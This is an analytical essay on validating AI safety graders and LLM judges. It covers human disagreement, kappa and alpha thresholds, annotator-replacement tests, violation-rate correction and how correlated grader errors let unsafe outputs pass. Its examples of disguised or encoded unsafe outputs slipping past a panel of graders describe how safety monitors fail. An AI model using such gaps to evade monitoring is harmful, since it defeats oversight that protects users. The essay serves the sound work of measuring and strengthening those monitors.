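Most tests of safety graders treat human disagreement as error. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, had 35 annotators label samples and took the majority vote as the reference. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.90 on test-item severity and 0.79 on response labels, which *MME-Safety* calls "comparable to human experts". The benchmark compared only the rankings of harmfulness scores, so its test would miss a grader that was uniformly too lenient. *IndicSafe*, the South Asian benchmark, used 18 bilingual annotators, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels.

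Even if disagreement between people is error, a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, so human agreement is not a ceiling. Suppose two people label outputs as safe or unsafe, and each makes independent errors on 20% of them. They agree on 68% of outputs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A perfect grader agrees with each of them on 80%.

Now suppose that nobody makes errors, but 80% of people hold one view of what counts as unsafe and 20% hold the opposite view on every output in the test. Two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time, and a grader that always sides with the larger group agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Both figures are the same as before, but a fifth of the population now considers the grader wrong on every output. Any agreement coefficient based only on these pairwise comparisons would be the same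 in both situations.

The pattern of dissent can show whether disagreement is error or a difference of view. If it is error, the dissenters change from one output to the next, but if it is a difference of view, the same people keep dissenting. A researcher can check this when the same raters judge many outputs, as in DICES, and can also ask people to rate some outputs twice. Real data will usually contain both kinds of disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call differences between raters "diversity" rather than "bias", but acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from carelessness, poor task design and low-quality items.

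The view that disagreement carries information has become influential in language research, where the computational linguist Barbara Plank called such disagreement "human label variation" in 2022. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) cite Plank's work in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* and add that one person may consider two ratings reasonable, because the output lacks context or the rubric defines "toxic" too loosely. They call this rating indeterminacy. A form that allows only one answer forces the person to choose, and people and models may choose differently.

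For example, suppose 40% of people think an output can only be called safe, 20% think it can only be called unsafe, and 40% would accept either label. If nine in ten of those who would accept either choose "safe", only 24% of people choose "unsafe" and the majority label is "safe". Now suppose a language model has the same split of opinions over many runs, but chooses "unsafe" in nine in ten of the runs where it would accept either label. It would answer "unsafe" 56% of the time. An ordinary test would count the model as wrong, even though it interprets the output exactly as people do.

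Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover raters' underlying opinions unless the options cover every combination of answers a rater might accept. They recommend asking raters to select every reasonable answer, or adding an option such as "maybe" with instructions to use it when both answers apply. The developer can then decide what to do with doubtful outputs. In the example, the majority label is "safe", but 60% of people consider "unsafe" reasonable. A content filter that removes anything at least half of people might call unsafe would therefore remove the output.

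Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes chose a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with these fuller answers. In one test on toxic comments, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight, but Mistral Small ranked first once the researchers allowed for multiple reasonable answers.

The toxicity result, however, depends on an assumption about how many people who hadn't called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. The researchers had to assume this because the original raters had given only forced choices. An earlier version of the analysis, with five judges, shows how much this assumption matters.

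| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The figures show how consistently each judge's decisions matched those based on human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Sonnet is far better at 0% and far worse at 40%, so we can't tell from the data alone which judge is better. To choose between judges, developers need to ask people directly about doubtful cases.

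### Setting the standard

Requiring a grader to be "as good as human agreement" is a weaker standard when people agree less. Suppose people make errors independently and at the same rate. A grader that agrees with individuals as often as they agree with one another then has the same error rate as they do. The table shows that error rate for yes-or-no verdicts.

| Agreement between two people | Error rate the standard accepts |
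|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 68% | 20% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 55% | 34% |

Lopsided ratings weaken the standard further. A grader that passed every DICES conversation would match just over 60% of the individual verdicts, while the best-matched pair of raters in Niu and colleagues' sample agreed 63% of the time. A chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa would score that grader at zero, but it wouldn't make the human benchmark demanding. If two raters have a kappa of 0.2, a grader with a kappa of 0.25 exceeds human agreement but may still miss most violations.

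Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a grader is bad, either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that their judges agreed with people about safety considerably less often than other studies report for general answer quality, and that self-harm was especially difficult. The judges may have handled those cases badly, or people may also disagree about which of two replies to a distressed user is safer. Measuring how often people agree with each other on the same pairs would help separate these explanations, but it wouldn't show how much error is acceptable.

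Whose judgments a grader should match depends on its purpose. Mishra and colleagues distinguish crowd raters, who indicate what different people consider harmful, from trained raters, who apply prescribed guidelines. A grader used to enforce a written policy should match the trained raters. If they disagree about whether a reply gives usable instructions for a weapon, probably either at least one of them has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and polling the public wouldn't settle it. The developer should clarify the policy, have experts resolve the difficult cases, and set separate limits on the grader's misses and false flags.

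The experts' errors limit how strict such a tolerance can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and experts mislabel 5% of the unsafe outputs and 5% of the safe ones. They label five unsafe outputs as safe and 45 safe outputs as unsafe, so the reference contains 140 "unsafe" outputs. A perfect grader would pass the 45 that are actually safe, giving it an apparent miss rate of 32%. A developer who insisted on a measured miss rate below 10% would reject it. Several experts could remove much of this problem by checking the outputs where the grader and the reference disagree, though they wouldn't find errors that the grader and the reference share.

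Comparing the grader with a human rater is also more informative when the developer measures both against the same reference. The developer can hold out one trained rater at a time, form a consensus from the others, and measure how often the grader and the held-out rater each disagree with it. The alternative annotator test turns a similar comparison into a formal rule. These comparisons show whether a grader could replace one of the raters, but if the raters are poor, a grader can pass by being only slightly better than they are.

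If the purpose is to predict which outputs people will find harmful, the reference should be the share of people who object, and the developer has to decide what share is too high. A majority label sets that limit at 50%, often without anyone having chosen it. Suppose 40 of the 104 DICES raters flag a conversation, including 15 of the 21 Asian raters (71%). The majority label is still "safe". A developer might instead decide to flag anything that at least 30% of all raters, or at least half of any sizeable group, consider unsafe. The tolerance would then limit how often the grader breaks that rule, with a separate miss rate for each group because an overall rate can hide poor results for a small group.

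This approach needs many raters per output. If 35% of people would flag an output, a panel of five will still label it "unsafe" by majority vote about 24% of the time, purely because of who is on it. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than using a better agreement measure did. Making the task clearer also helped a lot, since one rating per item with complete answer options worked as well as three without them.

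A developer can't afford 100 ratings for every output, but can collect that many for each of a few hundred outputs and use them to test the grader. The test would show whether the grader's score rises with the share of people who object, and whose ratings it tends to match when people disagree. The ratings can't determine how many objections are too many or whether a small group's objection should prevail. Someone has to decide that before the test, based on how much harm a wrong pass or a wrong flag would do.

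## Can an agreement score be turned into a tolerance?

Researchers often borrow a cut-off for an agreement coefficient, such as a kappa above 0.60 or an alpha of at least 0.80, instead of deciding how much error is acceptable. These cut-offs come from medicine, content analysis and essay marking, and none is based on the harm a wrong safety verdict does. An evaluator who knows the base rate can work out the highest error rates that a given kappa allows. But that kappa has to come from a comparison with reference labels, and the same labels give the error rates directly. It is usually better to start from the decision and limit the errors that affect it.

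### Where the cut-offs come from

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the best-known scale, with a verbal label for each range of kappa. Negative values are "poor", values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". The statistician Douglas Altman later relabeled everything up to 0.20 as "poor" and the top two ranges as "good" and "very good".

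Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording to discuss a single example, in which two neurologists reviewed the records of 218 patients for multiple sclerosis. They offered their divisions as benchmarks for that purpose and called them "clearly arbitrary". They also tested separately whether the neurologists used the diagnoses at different rates. Among the 149 patients from Winnipeg, one neurologist was certain of the disease in 84 cases and the other in 44. The published counts give kappas of about 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for those from New Orleans. Both are "fair" on the scale, but that label doesn't show how much the neurologists' rates differed, so the separate test was important. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints both sets of labels but notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

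The cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.667 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories so that researchers can study patterns in them. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, traced 0.80 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook about practice in that field. Krippendorff wrote that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. He was therefore describing when noisy labels would hide a relationship between variables. The 0.80 cut-off also required the disagreement to be random, because a pattern in the errors could produce a relationship that doesn't exist. Computational linguists adopted the number for kappa as well as alpha, and rarely checked whether the disagreement was random.

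Even within Krippendorff's approach, the user has to choose a level. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program, gives sample sizes for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff also treats agreement between independent coders as weaker evidence that data are reliable than accuracy against a trusted standard. Content analysts rely on agreement because they seldom have such a standard. An evaluator with good reference labels has less reason to rely on a rule designed for people without them.

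Automated essay scoring has a more elaborate rule, which dates from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, describe its three limits:

- The weighted kappa (with quadratic weights) or the correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
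- Agreement between the automated scorer and a person should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two people.
- The average automated and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 limit is based on its square, 0.49, which means the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variance in scores and error accounts for the other half. This does not explain why half is enough. The third limit catches a scorer that is consistently too strict or too lenient, which a correlation cannot do.

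### The tiers applied to language models

Researchers now apply Krippendorff's cut-offs to language models. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic interviews with refugees. Each model had to identify the speaker's main unmet need, using nine categories. Two experienced people had coded the same interviews with an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements to create the reference labels. The researchers classed a configuration as reliable if its alpha with the reference was at least 0.80, tentative if it was between 0.67 and 0.79, and unreliable below that. Thirty-two configurations were reliable, six tentative and eight unreliable.

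With 150 interviews, an alpha near 0.80 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction, so the lowest-scoring "reliable" model, at 0.807, could easily belong in the tier below.

Agreement scores also hide errors that would matter to an aid agency. In 19 of the interviews, the main problem was discrimination, for example when it kept someone from getting medical treatment. Of the 14 reliable models the researchers examined closely, six identified discrimination in fewer than 80% of these interviews. Those six tended to record the service the person had been denied, which would lead an agency to provide more of that service without addressing the discrimination. Gemini 3 Flash and o4-mini had identical alphas of 0.899, yet Gemini recognised discrimination more than 91% of the time and o4-mini was one of the six weak models. The two might differ on as few as three of the 19 interviews, but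 their alphas don't show any difference.

Marston and colleagues also set a limit on one kind of error, requiring that fewer than 1% of a model's codes have nothing to do with the interview. Seven of the 14 models met it. Two of the seven, o3 and GPT-oss-120b, were still weak on discrimination. The limit probably missed these errors because the denied service does appear in the interview, so they counted as near misses. The researchers conclude that overall reliability figures are not enough to decide whether to deploy a model.

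### One kappa, two very different graders

The same thing can happen with safety graders. The table compares grader A, from the first section, with grader E, which flags much less readily.

| | Grader A | Grader E |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs missed, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe outputs flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 3 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 890 | 937 |
| Kappa with the reference labels | 0.53 | 0.53 |

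Any cut-off on kappa would accept both graders or reject both. To choose between them, a developer has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. If a miss is no worse, E is better, because it makes 63 errors and A makes 110. A makes 40 fewer misses but 87 more false flags, so it is the better grader if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false flag. A developer screening for weapons instructions would probably choose A, while one that automatically closes users' accounts after a flag might prefer E.

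The same grader can also pass or fail a cut-off depending on the share of unsafe outputs in the test set. If half are unsafe, A's kappa is 0.70 and its flag rate is 0.10 standard deviations below the reference, so it meets the first and third limits for essay scoring. (For yes-or-no verdicts, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa.) If 10% are unsafe, its kappa is 0.53 and its flag rate is 0.23 standard deviations above the reference, so it fails both. If 1% are unsafe, its kappa is 0.12. On Landis and Koch's scale, A goes from "substantial" to "slight" even though it treats each output the same way. The label also depends on the choice of coefficient. In the hospital audit described earlier, agreement on the same decisions would be "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

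Reidsma and Carletta showed that labels with a high agreement score can also contain errors that a model will learn. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested the network on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels.

When the mistakes were random, the network largely ignored them and matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones, even when kappa between two such coders was low. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so testing it against the same coder's labels overstated its accuracy. The kappa needed to prevent this depended on how strongly the features predicted the true labels. With a very strong relationship, accuracy was overstated only when kappa was below about 0.55, but with a weak one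 it could be overstated even when kappa was above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single kappa threshold can work.

Reidsma and Carletta's simulation had one feature and five labels, so its exact turning points don't carry over to safety classifiers or reward models. The mechanism does carry over, because developers train both on labels that may contain consistent mistakes. To detect such mistakes, Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are related on the items where they disagree. This test is uninformative for yes-or-no verdicts, because labels that disagree are always opposite. An evaluator can instead count the disagreements in each direction and compare the counts across topics.

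### Working out the error behind a score

Some researchers keep the agreement score but derive the cut-off from the errors it allows. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* did this for a task in which people took time measurements from videos. The reference set was 300 measurements, averaged from three experts' results. The researchers then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of constant and random error to the reference, and calculated each one's alpha and percentage error. Plotting alpha against percentage error showed the largest error possible at each alpha, so the researchers could choose an acceptable error and read off the alpha required.

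The resulting cut-off was much stricter than 0.80. In a new group of trained evaluators, all had an alpha above 0.9 and would have passed the usual rule, but one, whose error was relatively high, failed the new cut-off.

For yes-or-no safety verdicts, simple arithmetic can replace the simulation. At a given kappa with the reference labels, a grader's miss rate is highest when it raises no false flags. The table gives the miss rate in that worst case.

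| Kappa with the reference | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% missed | 55% missed | 57% missed |
| 0.667 | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 17% | 18% |

A cut-off on kappa limits misses only loosely. At a base rate of 10%, a grader that meets the 0.80 standard may let through nearly a third of unsafe outputs. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% would require a cut-off of about 0.97. That cut-off would reject a grader that catches every unsafe output and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, since its kappa is 0.91. An evaluator who wants few misses would do better to limit the miss rate directly, which takes no more labels than calculating kappa.

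The table applies only to kappa between a grader and the reference. Kappa between two graders gives no such guarantee, because graders that miss the same outputs can still agree perfectly.

Casabianca and colleagues also worked from a statistic to its consequences. They took automated scores for one writing question in an English test, made them worse by controlled amounts, and measured the effect on pupils' final scores. Their statistic measures how much better the automated score predicts the average human rating than a guess of the overall mean would. They wanted an alternative to the standard rule because scores could meet it and still predict poorly. On another question, the automated scores had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average as the human scores, so they would normally have been acceptable, but they removed only 25% of the prediction error. The proposed guidelines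 vary with the length of the test and the stakes for the people taking it. For a safety grader, the equivalent of the final score is whatever the verdicts feed into, such as a reported violation rate or a decision to release a model.

### Could the grader replace a person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) addresses the choice between hiring another person and using a model. At least three people label the same set of outputs. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each output, whether that person or the grader agrees better with the remaining people. Whichever agrees better wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. The evaluator then tests statistically whether the grader's share of wins is greater than the person's share minus an allowance called ε. After repeating this test for each person and adjusting for the number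 of tests, the evaluator accepts the grader if it passes against at least half of the people.

The tolerance in this test, ε, represents the money and effort that the grader saves. It lets a cheaper grader pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the grader is compared with experts, 0.15 with skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 with crowd workers.

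Suppose that over 100 outputs a grader does better than the excluded person on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75, which puts it five percentage points behind. The grader counts as beating that person if ε is 0.2 (*p* ≈ 0.002) but not if ε is 0.1 (*p* ≈ 0.16), because 100 outputs are too few to show that the true gap is below ten points.

The suggested values give a grader the most leeway when it is compared with experts, because experts cost the most. That may be backwards for safety work, since developers tend to use experts for the topics where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the evaluator can justify, and mention the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason. But they chose their own suggested values partly by seeing which ones produced a mix of passes and failures. Above 0.3, all four models in that analysis passed on almost every dataset,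 and below 0.05 they failed on almost every one. A value in between makes the test informative, but passing at that value doesn't show that a grader is good enough for a particular use.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. One of those datasets is close to safety grading. In it, experts answered ten questions about replies to LGBTQ teenagers who had asked for support online. GPT-4o passed when the researchers pooled the questions. When they tested each question separately, all the models did well on whether the reply was sensitive, but there were four other questions on which no model passed.

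A larger problem is that when violations are rare, a grader can pass the test while missing all of them. If three experts agree on all of 100 outputs, ten of them unsafe, a grader that labels every output safe ties with each expert on the 90 safe outputs and loses on the other ten. That puts it ten points behind, but with ε at 0.2 it still passes against all three experts (*p* < 0.001). Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gives the most common label can pass on lopsided data, and they propose weighting the outputs so that each label counts equally.

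With this weighting, the grader that passes everything is 50 points behind and fails. Compared with experts who make no mistakes, grader A would be 15 points behind (the average of its 20% miss rate and 10% false-flag rate) and grader E about 30. Given enough outputs, the weighted test would accept A and reject E. But a grader that missed 35% of unsafe outputs and never flagged a safe one would be 17.5 points behind and could also pass. An evaluator who worries about misses therefore still needs a separate limit on them.

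In most of the datasets, 50 to 100 labelled items were enough when ε was 0.2, and 100 to 150 when it was 0.1. Safety evaluators will often need more, because a random sample of 100 outputs may contain hardly any violations. The test also scores the grader against the majority human label, so a grader that always matched the majority would get a perfect score even if a minority had good reason to object. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to such objections, but the evaluator has to choose how much.

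### Correcting a measured violation rate

When a decision depends only on the overall violation rate, an inaccurate grader can still be useful if its error rates are known. The rate it reports combines the violations it catches with the safe outputs it wrongly flags:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

The catch rate is 1 minus the miss rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relationship to turn a limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured one. Solving it for the true rate gives a correction:

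true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Grader A flags 17% of outputs, so the corrected rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which matches the true rate. Grader E flags only 4.3%, but its corrected rate is also 0.10. The correction works even for a grader that misses most violations, although it can't identify which outputs are violations.

Uncertainty in A's estimated error rates carries over into the corrected figure. If those rates come from 100 unsafe and 900 safe outputs with reference labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate runs from about 7% to 13%. Running A on millions more outputs would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

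The error rates also have to be the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. If a new model's harmless answers look more suspicious and A's false-flag rate rises from 10% to 13%, A will flag 19.7% of outputs. Correcting with the old error rates then gives a violation rate of 13.9% when the true rate is still 10%. The judges tested earlier on outputs from deliberate attacks were more accurate for some models than for others, so such shifts are realistic. Changing the rubric, the prompt or the grader's own model can also shift the error rates, so each change requires new estimates of them.

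Correction becomes impractical when violations are very rare. OpenAI's estimate for harassment was about one violation in 2,150 outputs, or 0.047%. If the estimate of A's false-flag rate were wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected violation rate would be wrong by 0.14 points, three times the estimated rate itself. Estimating A's false-flag rate to within 0.1 points would take about 350,000 labelled safe outputs. A grader with a much lower false-flag rate would require far fewer labels.

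### Certifying a model with an imperfect grader

A developer may not need an exact violation rate, only good evidence that it is below some limit. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this. The evaluator chooses the limit, *α*, and an acceptable risk of certifying a model that doesn't meet it, often 5%. A small set of human-labelled outputs gives estimates of the grader's catch rate *t* and false-flag rate *f*. The grader then labels a much larger set, and the model passes if the share of flagged outputs is below

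*α*′ − 1.645 × √[ *α*′(1 − *α*′)/*N* + *α*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *α*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ ]

Here *α*′ = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*α* is the grader's expected flag rate for a model exactly at the limit. *N* is the number of outputs that only the grader labelled, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs with human labels. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk. The three terms under the root allow for chance variation in the large set, the estimated catch rate and the estimated false-flag rate, so the test gets stricter when human labels are scarce.

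For example, a developer might want to use grader A on 10,000 outputs to show that a model's violation rate is below 15%. Grader A would flag 20.5% of the outputs from a model whose violation rate is exactly 15%.

| What the error rates are based on | Flag rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Exact knowledge | Below 19.8% |
| 100 unsafe and 900 safe outputs | Below 18.7% |
| 20 unsafe and 180 safe outputs | Below 16.6% |

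If the true violation rate is 10%, A will flag about 17% of outputs. The model passes with 1,000 human labels but fails with 200. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

The developer could also ignore the grader and test the human labels alone. With 200 labels, the model passes if fewer than about 10.8% are violations, so a sample with 20 violations would pass. Adding 10,000 verdicts from grader A turns that pass into a fail, because the uncertainty about A's errors outweighs the extra data. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a grader helps. At these violation rates, a grader that catches 80% of unsafe outputs must have a false-flag rate below about 2.3% to help. Graders C and D, at 2%, would just qualify. If the true violation rate were 1% and the limit 1.5%, the false-flag rate would need to be below about 0.3%.

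The condition is a tolerance because it depends on the decision and rules out any grader that would make the decision worse. It can't be written as a single kappa value because the catch rate and the false-flag rate enter it separately.

Feng and colleagues tried the test on two collections of toxic comments and on a set of model answers with safety labels. The rate of wrong certifications stayed around the intended 5%, and the test did better than human labels alone when the grader was good. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better than their test, especially with poor graders. It measures the average gap between human and automated labels on the small set and uses that gap to correct the automated average on the large one. Feng and colleagues accept their test's lower power because it shows how a grader's misses and false flags each affect the result, which helps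 a developer choose a grader.

The 5% guarantee is approximate. The proof allows an additional error that shrinks as the number of labels grows, and the researchers warn that the formula may be inaccurate when failures are rare. The test also treats the human labels as correct, which the researchers consider doubtful in areas such as safety, where people disagree. Developers need separate labelled data for choosing a grader, because the one that performs best on the calibration set may have done so by chance.

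Finding enough unsafe outputs to label may be the hardest part. At OpenAI's harassment rate, a random sample of 2,150 outputs would contain about one violation, too few to estimate a catch rate. Labelling only the outputs that the grader flags would find more violations but none that it missed, so the grader would appear to catch everything. The developer needs unsafe outputs from another source, such as user reports or expert searches. A second grader could also supply candidates, provided it doesn't miss the same outputs as the first.

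## What happens to agreement when graders share their errors?

When two graders make the same mistakes, their agreement coefficient rises, and more unsafe outputs get past both. The table shows this for graders A and B, which each miss 20 of 100 unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 90 of 900 safe ones. Each grader is right on 89% of outputs in every row, and only the overlap between their errors changes. The error correlation measures this overlap, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

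| Overlap between A's and B's errors | Joint misses | Joint false flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in common | 0 | 0 | 78.0% | 0.22 |
| Independent (correlation 0) | 4 | 9 | 80.6% | 0.31 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 12 | about 50 | 90.3% | 0.66 |
| Identical (correlation 1) | 20 | 90 | 100% | 1 |

Better graders could produce the same rise in agreement. Two graders that independently err on 5% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe outputs agree on 90.5% of outputs and have a kappa of 0.61. They jointly miss about 1 in 400 unsafe outputs. When the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, their agreement is almost the same and their kappa is slightly higher, but they jointly miss 12 in 100 unsafe outputs.

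### The joint miss rate

The number of joint misses depends on each grader's miss rate and on the error correlation. For each unsafe output, record a 1 if a grader misses it and a 0 if it doesn't. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the covariance between the two records is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

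joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For A and B this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The same formula gives joint false flags if false-flag rates replace the miss rates.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for pairs of language models that accept the same false claim. They also give the limits that the error rates alone place on the overlap:

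max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

If two graders have miss rates of 10% and 5%, their joint miss rate is 0.5% when their errors are independent. It can rise to at most 5%, which happens when the worse grader misses everything the better one misses. Even then, the correlation between their errors is only 0.69, because the worse grader also misses cases that the better one catches. A correlation well below 1 can therefore mean that the worse grader catches nothing the better one misses.

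This overlap determines how many misses a developer can find by sending every disagreement to a person. B flags 80% of the unsafe outputs that A misses when their errors are independent, 40% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and none when the errors are identical.

Choosing a less correlated partner for A doesn't always lower the joint miss rate. If A's partner made independent errors but missed 60% of unsafe outputs, the joint miss rate would be 12%, the same as for A and B at a correlation of 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the correlation term is often small next to *p*₁*p*₂, so reducing the correlation may achieve little. That holds for graders with high error rates, but correlation matters far more for very accurate graders. If two graders each miss only 1% of unsafe outputs, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to about 0.31%.

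### Juries and common causes

The case for using several graders goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that jurors are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as a jury of odd size grows, and it approaches certainty. If graders each miss 20% of unsafe outputs independently, a majority vote of three graders misses 10.4% and a majority vote of nine misses 2%.

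Graders' errors can be related even if the graders never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but common causes can still make the votes correlate. Jurors may hear the same misleading witness or have learned the same way of reasoning. Safety graders read the same output under the same rubric and may have learned from the same data.

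In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the defendant's actual guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In most courtrooms, the latest common cause is the evidence all the jurors saw. Similarly, if an output contains a dangerous instruction in a code that no grader can read, adding graders won't reveal it.

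A theorem can allow for common causes of error by assuming that graders err independently only within each kind of output. But then some kinds of output may mislead most graders. Suppose one unsafe output in six is disguised, for instance as fiction, and each grader misses 95% of the disguised outputs and 5% of the others. Each grader then misses 20% of unsafe outputs overall.

| Graders in the majority vote | Independent errors | One in six disguised | Identical errors |
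|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% missed | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.2% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 16.7% | 20% |

In the middle column, a larger panel corrects the occasional misses on plain outputs but becomes almost certain to pass the disguised ones, so the miss rate can't fall below one in six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit as the group's being unable to "beat the facts".

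### The effective number of raters

The loss from correlated errors can also be expressed as a smaller panel. Suppose *k* graders give numerical scores, each score has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error combines *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by *k*². This comes to σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*. For *n* independent graders the variance would be σ²/*n*, so the correlated panel is worth

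*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. This is the effective number of raters. As the panel grows, it levels off at 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for any set of related estimates and found the upper bounds "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to the errors of nine language-model judges and found that the panel was worth only about two independent judges. The limit of 1/ρ assumes that new graders are as correlated with the panel as its existing members are, so adding a grader that works differently could take the panel past that limit.

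The effective number describes the precision of an average and does not determine how often all the graders fail at once. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of unsafe outputs, and each pair jointly misses 4%. Every pairwise correlation is zero, so the effective number is 3. If the errors are fully independent, all three graders miss the same output 0.8% of the time. But with the same pairwise figures, that rate could be 4%, if the third grader misses every output that two graders miss, or it could be zero. A developer who wants to know how often the whole panel fails has to count those failures directly.

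To measure how much accuracy a panel loses when its judges' errors are correlated, Kohli simulated judges that erred independently but kept their real error rates on items of low, medium and high difficulty. The difference between simulated and actual accuracy measures the effect of dependence that difficulty doesn't explain. This helps diagnose why graders fail together, but it can understate the practical problem. In the example with disguised outputs, adjusting for the disguise would make the errors look independent, though the panel would still pass nearly all of those outputs.

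### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Some statistical methods try to estimate graders' accuracy from their verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene presented the best-known one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the true answers were unavailable.

A typical calculation starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdicts. It estimates each rater's error rates against those labels, uses the error rates to estimate the probability that each item belongs to each category, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. A rater who often agrees with the others gets low estimated error rates, and therefore more influence over the labels in the next round.

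The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one rater's error reveals nothing about another's. This assumption enters through a product over raters in the likelihood, which the manual for the statistics program Stan writes out in full. For safety verdicts, with a base rate *b*, the probability of a set of verdicts on one output is

*b* × ∏ P(rater's verdict | unsafe) + (1 − *b*) × ∏ P(rater's verdict | safe)

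where ∏ means multiplying over all the raters. Each additional rater contributes another factor, as if it were a fresh piece of evidence.

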